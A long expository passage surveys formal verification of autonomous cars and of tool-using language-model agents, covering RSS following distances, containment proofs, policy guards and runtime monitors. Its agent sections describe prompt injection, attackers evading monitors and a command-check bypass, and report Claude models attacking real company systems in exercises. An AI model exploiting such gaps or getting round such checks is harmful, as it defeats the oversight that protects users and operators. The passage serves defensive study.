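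Any theorem about collisions must assume something about other drivers. Researchers have left these drivers out of the theorem, computed everywhere they could legally go, or assumed that they follow certain rules of reasonable conduct.

### Proofs about what the agent believes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) leave other drivers out of their proof. They prove that the program never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but don't try to prove that nothing bad happens.

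"Believes" has a technical meaning here. In a belief-desire-intention agent, the beliefs are a list of statements the program currently treats as true, the desires are its long-term goals, and the intentions are the goals it is now acting on. The programmer supplies plans, each with an event that triggers it, the beliefs it requires and the actions to take. One of their examples is a cruise-control agent that works roughly like this:

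    goal: drive at the speed limit
        if beliefs include "safe" and the driver touches no pedal: accelerate
        otherwise: wait
    when "safe" disappears from the beliefs: brake

Another part of the car uses speeds and distances to compute what is "safe", with a formula that Sarah Loos and colleagues had already proved correct in KeYmaera.

The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to any earlier point and try a different continuation. Each time the agent acts, AJPF tries every possible combination of new sensor information. This needs no model of the road, but it over-approximates. It includes cases where the driver presses the brake and the accelerator at once, although a broken sensor might report that. Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes "safe", and that a more elaborate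 version changes lanes only when it believes the new lane is safe. So the agent's goals and lane rules never make it break the condition that the proof by Loos's team depends on.

The method also puts the remaining assumptions in the theorem itself, where readers can see them and object, rather than in the code of a simulated world. In a simpler example, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. AJPF can show that a robot that never sees anyone will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, we must also assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. If the person moved, the two could keep missing each other forever.

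AJPF is very slow, as its developers acknowledge. These are some of its verification times for an agent that steers a satellite into formation. The property checked differs somewhat from row to row.

| What can go wrong | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
| one particular thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| any of the three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

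That is between three and seven states a second. Still, the work exposed errors that simulation and physical tests had missed, such as in how the agent responds when a thruster it has just repaired reports a new fault.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to a platoon, in which a professional drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back and then gives permission. AJPF took around 12 hours to verify the agent in a single vehicle, including the property that it never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed.

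Verifying the whole platoon with AJPF was infeasible because there were too many possible combinations of beliefs and messages, so Kamali and colleagues built a second model by hand from timed automata that contain only the agents' messages and delays. Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, took less than 3 seconds to verify properties of a leader and three other vehicles, such as that a vehicle gets permission only after the gap has opened. Kamali and colleagues also proved that the two sets of results can be combined, as long as the simple automata describe the agents and vehicles correctly.

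The verified program doesn't cover steering and distance control, which the team left to ordinary control engineering. It also has no procedure for late radio messages, because adding one made the state space so large that AJPF couldn't verify any property. The proofs therefore apply only to a platoon whose communication works. The program doesn't include the platoon's response when communication fails, which is probably where one would most want a proof.

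In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) tried to simplify such agents. Their agents carry out all applicable plans at once and don't distinguish goals from beliefs, so a Markov chain can describe their decisions. A probabilistic model checker can then analyse the chain, but only if someone supplies a probability for everything the sensors might report.

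Proofs about a program's beliefs are useful if the worry is that it will make worse choices than a human driver with the same information. They give a cyclist much less assurance of safety, because a car that fails to detect the cyclist and drives straight on can satisfy every property in these papers.

### Everywhere another car could legally be

Matthias Althoff and colleagues do include the other drivers in their verification. While the car is driving, its computer works out every position each other road user could reach in the next few seconds, and the car carries out only manoeuvres that avoid all of those positions.

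Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s and its tyres let it accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds it must be within 4t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. This circle has a radius of 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two, when it is about nine lanes wide. On an ordinary two-lane road, the oncoming car could therefore always hit ours, so no manoeuvre would pass the check.

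*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that Althoff's team removes this problem by excluding behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible. If the oncoming car keeps to its lane, doesn't reverse and obeys a speed limit of 15 m/s, then after two seconds it is between 14 and 30 metres further along its own lane, and our lane is free.

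According to the same paper, such a guarantee extends one or two seconds ahead. To stay safe for longer, the car must keep a fallback manoeuvre ready while it looks for a better one. The fallback must end somewhere the car can remain, such as at a standstill in its lane. In 2020 Christian Pek, Althoff and colleagues tested a method of this kind on recorded city traffic.

This removes the need for a proof in advance about all possible streets, because the computer deals only with the street in front of it. But it has to finish each computation in a fraction of a second, and it can include only the road users that its sensors have found. It can also respond when an assumption fails. If a driver crosses the centre line, the program can stop assuming that this driver keeps to a lane and compute a larger set, though by then there may be no safe manoeuvre left.

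### Rules of reasonable conduct

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes fixed rules that a car can check with a little arithmetic. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" begins with the limits of testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, showing this by test drives takes about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the tests must start again whenever the software changes. The paper argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because other drivers react to what the car does. A simulator's model of those drivers may correctly predict the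 accident rate of one driving program but be wrong about another, whose odd habits confuse people in ways nobody has simulated.

Proving that a car will never be in a collision is impossible too. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars around it close in, and a car that avoided all such situations would have to stay in the car park. Human drivers face the same problem, and the law asks them only for reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into five rules:

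1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move in front of them.
3. Don't force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

Informal rules for safe driving are too vague to prove anything about, so each needs a mathematical version for every kind of traffic situation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes such a version as a pair: a condition the car can check now, such as a minimum distance, and a proper response, such as braking, that is certain to prevent a collision if it begins while the condition holds. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, because the car assumes that others behave responsibly and its own rules guarantee responsible behaviour to them.

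### The following distance

The first rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the one in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows, at a rate B. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a, for the time r it takes to react, and then brakes at a rate of at least b.

While it is still reacting, the rear car travels vr + ar²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ar. It then needs a further (v + ar)²/(2b) to stop. The leader stops after w²/(2B). If B is larger than b, the gap is smallest either at the very start or when both cars have stopped, because once their speeds are equal, the leader is always the slower of the two. The rear car is therefore safe if the gap is greater than

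d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or greater than zero if this is negative.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with r = 1 second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31.5 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 33 m/s, and another 136.1 while braking. The leader stops after 56.3 metres, so the required distance is about 111 metres. It depends a lot on the assumed braking:

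| Rear car brakes at no less than | Leader brakes at no more than | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 168 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |

The third row corresponds to the ground robot's moving-obstacle theorem, where an obstacle could stop instantly.

The formula also gives the hardest braking by the leader that a given gap allows for. A car that leaves the two-second gap many drivers learn, 60 metres at this speed, relies on the leader never braking harder than about 4.2 m/s². Seshia and colleagues want a car to identify and monitor assumptions of this kind, but the car can detect that this one is false only once the leader is already braking.

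Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to a whole journey by induction. The car starts from a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car gives the proper response until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and the response prevents a collision in the meantime.

The rules are also designed so that a car can consider each neighbour separately, work out the highest acceleration that neighbour permits, and obey the strictest limit. Ten neighbours then require ten small calculations. Considering them jointly would involve 3^10, or 59,049, combinations for a single moment if each neighbour could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. A small change to the rules would break this method. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to brake for the car in front and accelerate for the one behind at the same time.

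The published proof was a pen-and-paper one. *Slow Down, Move Over* later gave a machine-checked version in KeYmaera X for driving along a lane, and proved that the rule is optimal as well as safe. It also compiled the model into Python to compare it with simulated cars.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. For example, a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 10 m/s. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and, for simplicity, reacts at once, while the lorry can brake at only 2 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry 25, so the formula requires a gap of 31.25 metres. But if both brake when they are 32 metres apart, the car hits the lorry after 2.7 seconds at a relative speed of 4 m/s. The formula allows this collision because it compares only the calculated stopping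 positions, and the car's is behind the lorry's.

The original proof states the assumption that the leader brakes harder than the rear car, so the theorem is correct but does not cover this case. The danger arises when an engineer who wants a shorter gap enters the lorry's real braking limit. With the cautious figure of 8 m/s² for the lorry, the formula would have given a gap of 50 metres, which is enough. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula that covers both cases.

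### Collisions without blame

By the theorem, a car that follows the rules won't cause an accident, but it can still be in one. If the leader in the first row of the table brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that does the least the rule requires hits it at about 9.5 m/s, though the rear car is not at fault under the rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee the absence of collisions, so a guarantee can only cover blame. Their fifth rule also obliges a car to avoid an accident that would be someone else's fault, if it can do so without causing another. In the example, a rear car that braked at 8 m/s² would stop with more than 50 metres to spare. They add that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules.

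The last reply is true but doesn't help much while most drivers are human. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that where the line between them belongs depends on what a particular society accepts. The braking limit, for example, can determine who is at fault. If a driver brakes at 9 m/s² for a child and the car behind hits her car, most people would blame the car behind, but she would be at fault under a rule with a limit of 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the rules to agree with human judgement, and they argue that regulators should set the numbers. That seems right, since a manufacturer could otherwise choose the limits that determine whether it is at fault.

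Some violations happen without anyone choosing them. Hasuo's example of an excluded case is a lead vehicle stopped dead by a comet. More commonly, the lead vehicle crashes into something, which stops it faster than any brakes could.

Hasuo thinks settling blame is valuable in itself, because unclear liability discourages companies from deploying automated cars. That may be so, but a passenger would want to know how many collisions will still happen. That depends on how often other people break the rules, which only data from real traffic can show.

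### The cost of caution

At 30 m/s, a car takes nearly four seconds to cover a gap of 111 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps this distance, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour, compared with 1,660 at a two-second gap. Other drivers would also keep moving into the space.

Koopman and colleagues explain why it is hard to avoid using cautious numbers for braking. The rear car can't know how hard the leader can brake, because the leader's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Nor does it know exactly how hard it can brake itself, since brakes overheat, get wet and wear out. A single rule for all conditions would have to cover a car that reaches ice just as it starts to brake, while the leader is on dry road. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 1 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 520 metres. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that drove like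 this.

Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which the car operates into many small domains, such as dry and level or wet and downhill, and to prove safety separately in each, using numbers suited to that domain. The uncertainty is then confined to whether the car has identified its current domain correctly, which is expressed as a probability. The proofs within each domain remain ordinary proofs. A sudden change of domain during braking is still a problem.

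Mobileye replies that RSS was always meant to prevent overly defensive driving. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that such driving would block traffic and limit how widely anyone could deploy the cars, and it adapts the rules to systems that brake early on behalf of a human driver. Different parameter values can also shorten the required gap. Hasuo quotes an example from another study with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the same braking limits as above. At 30 m/s, this gives a gap of 70 metres, or about 1,440 cars an hour. Rules that let the car swerve as well as brake would allow even shorter gaps.

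Another difficulty is that each traffic situation needs its own rule, with a condition, response and proof, and Hasuo describes the number of situations as huge. Proving that a complete driving program, with its learned components, always obeys the rules would also be very hard. Hasuo therefore recommends using RSS in a Simplex arrangement, with the rule's condition as the switch and its proper response as the simple controller. In situations without a rule, the unverified program operates without a proved guarantee. Proofs of existing rules remain valid as new rules are added, so the set of covered situations can only grow.

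### Standards and cars on the road

Koopman and colleagues report that RSS was running in Mobileye's test vehicles by 2019. Hasuo mentions a software library of RSS rules that works with the simulation tools of Baidu's Apollo driving system. In its annual report of February 2025, Mobileye still described RSS as part of its driving technology.

Standards have adopted explicit assumptions more readily than proofs based on them. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists what a safety model should assume about other road users, including how hard a vehicle ahead might brake, but leaves the values to whoever applies it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep to their lane automatically, gives numbers. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is more than u/12 + 0.35 seconds, where u is the closing speed in m/s. This is equivalent to a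 following distance for a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 12 m/s, it comes to 1.35 seconds, or about 16 metres. Manufacturers show that they comply through tests and audits, and do not have to supply a proof.

The best public evidence about driverless cars in service is statistical. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of the cars' driving with human benchmarks and found that the cars had far fewer crashes with injuries. By the arithmetic of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, that is enough driving to learn a good deal about injuries, but about 500 times too little to show that the cars are a thousand times less likely than people to kill someone.

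## Language-model agents that use software tools

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools. It acts by writing requests, for example to read a file, refund a customer or run a program. It has no limits like those on a car, which can only steer, accelerate and brake. Even a physical model that allows every possible movement confines the car to a small area for the next second.

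Nobody knows how to prove that the language model itself will always choose safe requests. The proof would have to cover every text the model might read, and for most texts there is no formal definition of a safe response. The text might also include a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The closest existing results bound how often a model's output breaks a simple rule, such as not revealing personal data, for a specified set of prompts.

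Moon and Varshney argue in *Containment Verification* (2026) that training, testing and monitoring a model all leave its safety dependent on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. Current work therefore assumes that the model may request anything, and verifies the ordinary program that its requests have to pass through. Monitors for learned robot controllers use the same approach.

### A proof that covers every request

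Moon and Varshney applied this idea to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that passes a language model's requests to tools. They used Dafny, the language of the IronFleet project, and declared the language model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action. Since the declaration specifies nothing else about this value, a proof has to hold for every possible Action.

PocketFlow's Action type has four variants. Under the policy, the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. If the model outputs a request for anything else, the framework takes no action and records this.

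The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, an abstract model M and a more detailed model I, which accept the same actions. The theorem has four conditions:

- M obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- M and I start in matching states.
- Whenever their states match and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action that has a matching effect and leads to a matching state.
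- If M's step obeys its policy, the matching step of I obeys the real policy.

Therefore, I always obeys the real policy, whatever the language model does. If we feed the actions from any run of I to M one at a time, M can always accept the next one, by the third condition. By the first condition, each of M's steps obeys M's policy, so by the fourth, each of I's steps obeys the real policy.

The theorem is easy to prove. The harder part is writing M, I and the policy for a particular framework and showing that they meet the conditions. Moon and Varshney had Claude models do this for two small PocketFlow workflows, in four runs that used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens each. Dafny then checked the proof for each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

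The specification was harder to get right than the proof. In one workflow, the agent could read only documents on an approved list, but the policy template covered only files and tool calls. When the AI writing the specification could see the program's code, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and it didn't restrict which documents the agent could read. Three automatic checks for bad specifications missed this. When the AI couldn't see the code, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the property did restrict what the agent could read.

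### What the interface has to include

The theorem concerns the effects in the model. To apply it to a real agent, we must also assume what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. If the agent can also reach the network through another Python library, the theorem doesn't cover what it does there. The theorem also doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox.

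The effects in the model must also match the real effects. The published proof shows that the name of every file the agent reads begins with the name of the workspace folder. On Linux, /work/../etc/passwd begins with /work but refers to a file outside that folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". Unless some other part of the system resolves such names first, the agent could satisfy the theorem and still read the password file.

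The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the agent used an approved tool.

### Rules about customers and payments

PocketFlow's policy applies to one request at a time, but a company's rules for a customer-service agent usually depend on what has already happened, such as whether the customer has confirmed a refund. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean for simulated shops, airlines and phone companies. The 583 lines of rules cover 43 tools. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no information is missing. The team proved that the program making this decision follows the rules' formal meaning for every possible history.

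In tests with five language models, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 calls that its rules forbid, and agents with it made none. This is expected, because LeanGuard enforces the same rules that define a violation. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when it told them which rule they had broken. The team also had a language model compare the agents' behaviour with the original written policies. It found violations in 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 6.5% of guarded ones. Some of the violations it reported in guarded conversations were its own mistakes, but others involved requirements that the Lean rules left out.

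In a second set of tests, attackers gave the agents harmful instructions directly, and LeanGuard cut the success rate of these attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents were allowed to read records but not change them, so the share of legitimate tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. For the phone company, whose legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the share stayed at about 75%.

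Translating a written policy into formal rules can also introduce errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one language model to write rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and another to criticise them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured errors in such translations. A language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. Of the 79 candidate rules for an airline, 37% had structural faults of this kind.

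NOMOS finds these faults with simple checks, without a theorem prover. The rules that passed cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and each decision took microseconds. When Yu and colleagues instead had a language model judge every such call, the simulations took 74% longer. The checks establish that a rule can work, but not that it matches what the policy's author intended.

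Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. Both protected the same agent in a simulated bank.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

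One task was to pay a bill stored in a file. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. This stops an attacker from redirecting the payment by putting a different account number in the file, but it also blocks the genuine payment, because the genuine account number appears only in the file.

Checking a rule about earlier events also requires a trustworthy record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues applied five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion, to recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every deletion or payment. More specific rules about where a payee's details came from worked better, but by planting one line of text, an attacker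 could evade a simple version in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. This attack stopped working when the rule accepted details only from the lookup that was supposed to supply them.

### Facts that are only probable

All these rules treat facts as true or false, but often nobody knows for certain whether a file is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a rule.

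One example is an agent that removes confidential data from file A, merges the result with file B, and emails the merged file to another company. A classifier gives a 90% probability that A is confidential and a 20% probability that B is. The tool that removes confidential data fails 10% of the time.

The cleaned version of A is confidential only if A was confidential and the tool failed. The probability of both is at most 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%. The merged file is confidential if either part is, so the probability that it is confidential is at most 10% + 20% = 30%.

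If the three facts were independent, the probability would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%, and a monitor that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would let this one through. Assuming independence can be much more misleading than this. Suppose the agent runs the cleaning tool twice on a confidential file, and each run has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that both runs fail is 1% if they are independent, but it is still 10% if the tool always misses the same kind of name.

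For longer runs, the exact worst case can be computed with a linear program that has one unknown for every combination of true and false facts. The example has six facts, counting the intermediate files, and so 64 combinations, but the number doubles with each added fact, which soon makes this method impractical. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers for forty facts. This approximation covers every real possibility but may also include impossible ones, so the calculated risk can be too high but never too low.

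The tests used recorded command sequences and tool calls from two benchmarks, with alarm thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. The new method flagged every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and at least 98% of its alarms were correct. A simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky runs in one benchmark. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier method that also never understates the risk.

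These experiments measured how close the bound is to the exact worst case, not how often real agents leak data. The team generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules because computing the exact answer would have taken too long. The team also assumed that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, which is a strong assumption when an attacker may have written some of the text a classifier judges.

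### A small risk, a thousand times

The bound on the chance of a leak becomes useless on long runs. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leaking something and nobody knows how failures at different steps are related, the only safe bound for the whole run is the sum of the per-step chances, which reaches 100% at 1,000 steps.

| Steps | Upper bound (sum) | If failures are independent | If all steps fail together |
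|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.1% |

The calculation is correct, and the total risk equals the sum if no two steps ever fail in the same run. But after 1,000 steps, the true risk could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, so the bound gives no information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this can happen however small the initial probabilities are, if the run is long enough and keeps merging information from many sources.

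One remedy is to find out how the failures are related, since the method can use that information. Another is to make each step safer. To keep the bound for 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step must be below 0.001%. With the statistical method the team recommends for measuring failure rates, it takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

### When the action is a program

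The calculation also requires a model of what each command does. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that real agents write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. If an agent writes a script and then asks to run it, the effect of that request depends on the whole program. By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine correctly for every such program whether it will leak data. LeanGuard avoids the problem by refusing general shell commands, but a programming agent can do very little without them.

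Some tools inspect a command before it runs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each command by its structure, the files it names and its resemblance to known attacks, and sends unclear cases to a language model. It takes 2.3 milliseconds on average and wrongly blocks 0.9% of harmless commands. Its reported accuracy implies that it catches about three-quarters of dangerous ones. The scoring is heuristic, so it doesn't prove that a command is safe, and attackers can disguise commands. Liu and colleagues mention a flaw in Claude Code's check for read-only commands that let commands get past it, for example by using a variable in place of a space.

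*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the command first and checks it afterwards. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, intercepts its network requests, and records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). It keeps the changes and forwards the network requests only if a policy written in Lean allows everything the command did. This avoids Rice's theorem because Tether checks only what the program did on this run, not what it might do on every input.

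Suppose servers.csv is confidential and report.txt is not:

| Command | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| upload report.txt | public data leaves the computer | allow |
| copy servers.csv over report.txt | report.txt becomes confidential | allow |
| upload report.txt | confidential data would leave | block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that examined each command separately could not tell them apart. Tether also can't track what a program does with data in memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing information from the first, which over-approximates the flow of data.

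On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Lean can prove that a policy enforces a general rule, such as no network access after reading a confidential file. But the step from system calls to effects is part of the trusted base, and the team tested it with fuzzing instead of proving it correct. Attacks through databases or background programs are out of scope because Tether can't trace those in detail, though it can block all access to them.

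### Harm outside the interface

Tether's scope also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rules. Suppose a company asks an agent to improve its login program, and the agent adds a flaw that lets anyone in. Tether treats this as an ordinary change to a file the agent may edit. Checking whether the change is harmful would require verifying the login program, which needs its own specification and environment model.

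Other harms depend on how people react. LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from doing harm through what it tells someone. In the customer-service and travel tests, such attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as getting them to ignore a patient's allergies, also often succeeded despite LeanGuard. Proving that an answer is harmless would require a model of what the patient or doctor will do after reading it.

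The agent's surroundings can also differ from what its operators believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, because test computers that were supposed to be offline were connected to the internet by mistake. A verified monitor that allowed attacks on any reachable system, on the assumption that all were simulated, would have allowed these attacks too.

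## Proposals to verify AI against a model of the world

Monitoring an agent's tool calls can't establish whether a refund or a piece of medical advice will do harm later. Proving anything about such harm requires a model of what happens after the agent acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models for AI in general. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Russell, Tegmark, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

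The scheme has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, like an environment model that covers a much larger environment. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. As with the ground robot's monitor, verification doesn't require anyone to understand the AI itself.

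The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible. How much of the world must be modelled therefore depends on the specification. Verifying that a program never sends a particular file requires a model of a computer, while verifying that no human comes to harm requires a model of nearly everything. The paper's possible applications range from translating C programs into Rust to stabilising the climate.

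Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a fair argument for having models, but bridge engineers achieved the lower rate mostly by measuring materials and using generous safety margins, not by formal proofs.

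### Three scales

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
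| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for a few simple properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | logic, with neural networks standing for some concepts | automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written, from parts that people have audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
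| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. An ordinary formal proof is at level 9, with a bound of zero. A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. When Katz's team proved that an aircraft stays on the runway, their verifier was at about level 9, but the images came from a trained generator, which is level 1.

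A level 4 world model is a sound abstraction, meaning an over-approximation with a proof. For the water tank, one would have to prove that the equation for the water level allows everything real water can do in a minute. The paper says that models engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would be at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because Jeannin's team wrote their model of an encounter by hand, and its intruder flies in a straight line, which doesn't follow from physics.

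The paper accepts that hand-written models won't be enough for things like the world economy, and suggests that AI could write the models instead. A language model could express a theory as a probabilistic program, which people can read and audit. Or a neural network could learn a distribution over possible theories from data, so that the verifier considers several theories instead of relying on the single best guess.

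### Keeping the lights on

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann writes that using AI to balance an electricity grid could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A small version of this problem shows what the world model would contain.

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. If it falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. In Britain the normal frequency is 50 hertz, and automatic switches start disconnecting customers if it falls to 48.8. The specification might be that the probability of such disconnections in any year is at most some small number.

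Part of the model is physics. With supply S and demand D in gigawatts, and E the energy stored in the spinning generators in gigawatt-seconds, the frequency changes at a rate of about

f' = 25(S − D)/E.

If E is 200, a shortfall of 1 gigawatt (GW) takes the frequency down to 48.8 in 9.6 seconds, unless reserves start up first.

Other parts are probabilities. Suppose there are two 1 GW power stations and, according to records, each fails in one half-hour out of 10,000. The operator keeps 1 GW in reserve, so customers lose power only if both stations fail in the same half-hour.

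Nobody may know how often that happens. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that have a known probability from uncertainty that nobody can put a number on, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both. The usual way is to include a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The verifier must then prove, for every distribution P in the set, that

P(blackout) ≤ δ,

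where δ is the highest acceptable probability. In the example, the size of the set matters enormously.

| What the model assumes about the two stations | Blackouts |
|---|---|
| failures are independent | one in 5,700 years |
| one failure in a hundred brings down the other station too | one in 57 years |
| failures may be related in any way | up to 1.75 a year |

People are a third kind of ingredient in the model. It can treat their behaviour as nondeterministic, listing what they might do without assigning probabilities. Suppose electric-car owners may add up to 0.5 GW of demand at any moment. An operator with 2.5 GW of reserve could cover this surge and the loss of both stations, and the proof would need no probabilities. But the reserve would be expensive, and it would have to make up the whole shortfall within 3.8 seconds. As with the following distance between cars, planning for everything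 others might do in the model makes the proof easy but requires a larger safety margin.

The British power cut of 9 August 2019 shows the danger of leaving something out of a model. When lightning struck a power line north of London, the grid operator held 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. Within a minute and a half, an offshore wind farm, parts of a gas power station and many small generators had disconnected, 1,878 megawatts in total, and more than a million customers lost power. A model that assumed independent failures would have given this combination a probability near zero. Using a wide enough set of probability distributions would have allowed for it, but only if the model's designers had included the small generators.

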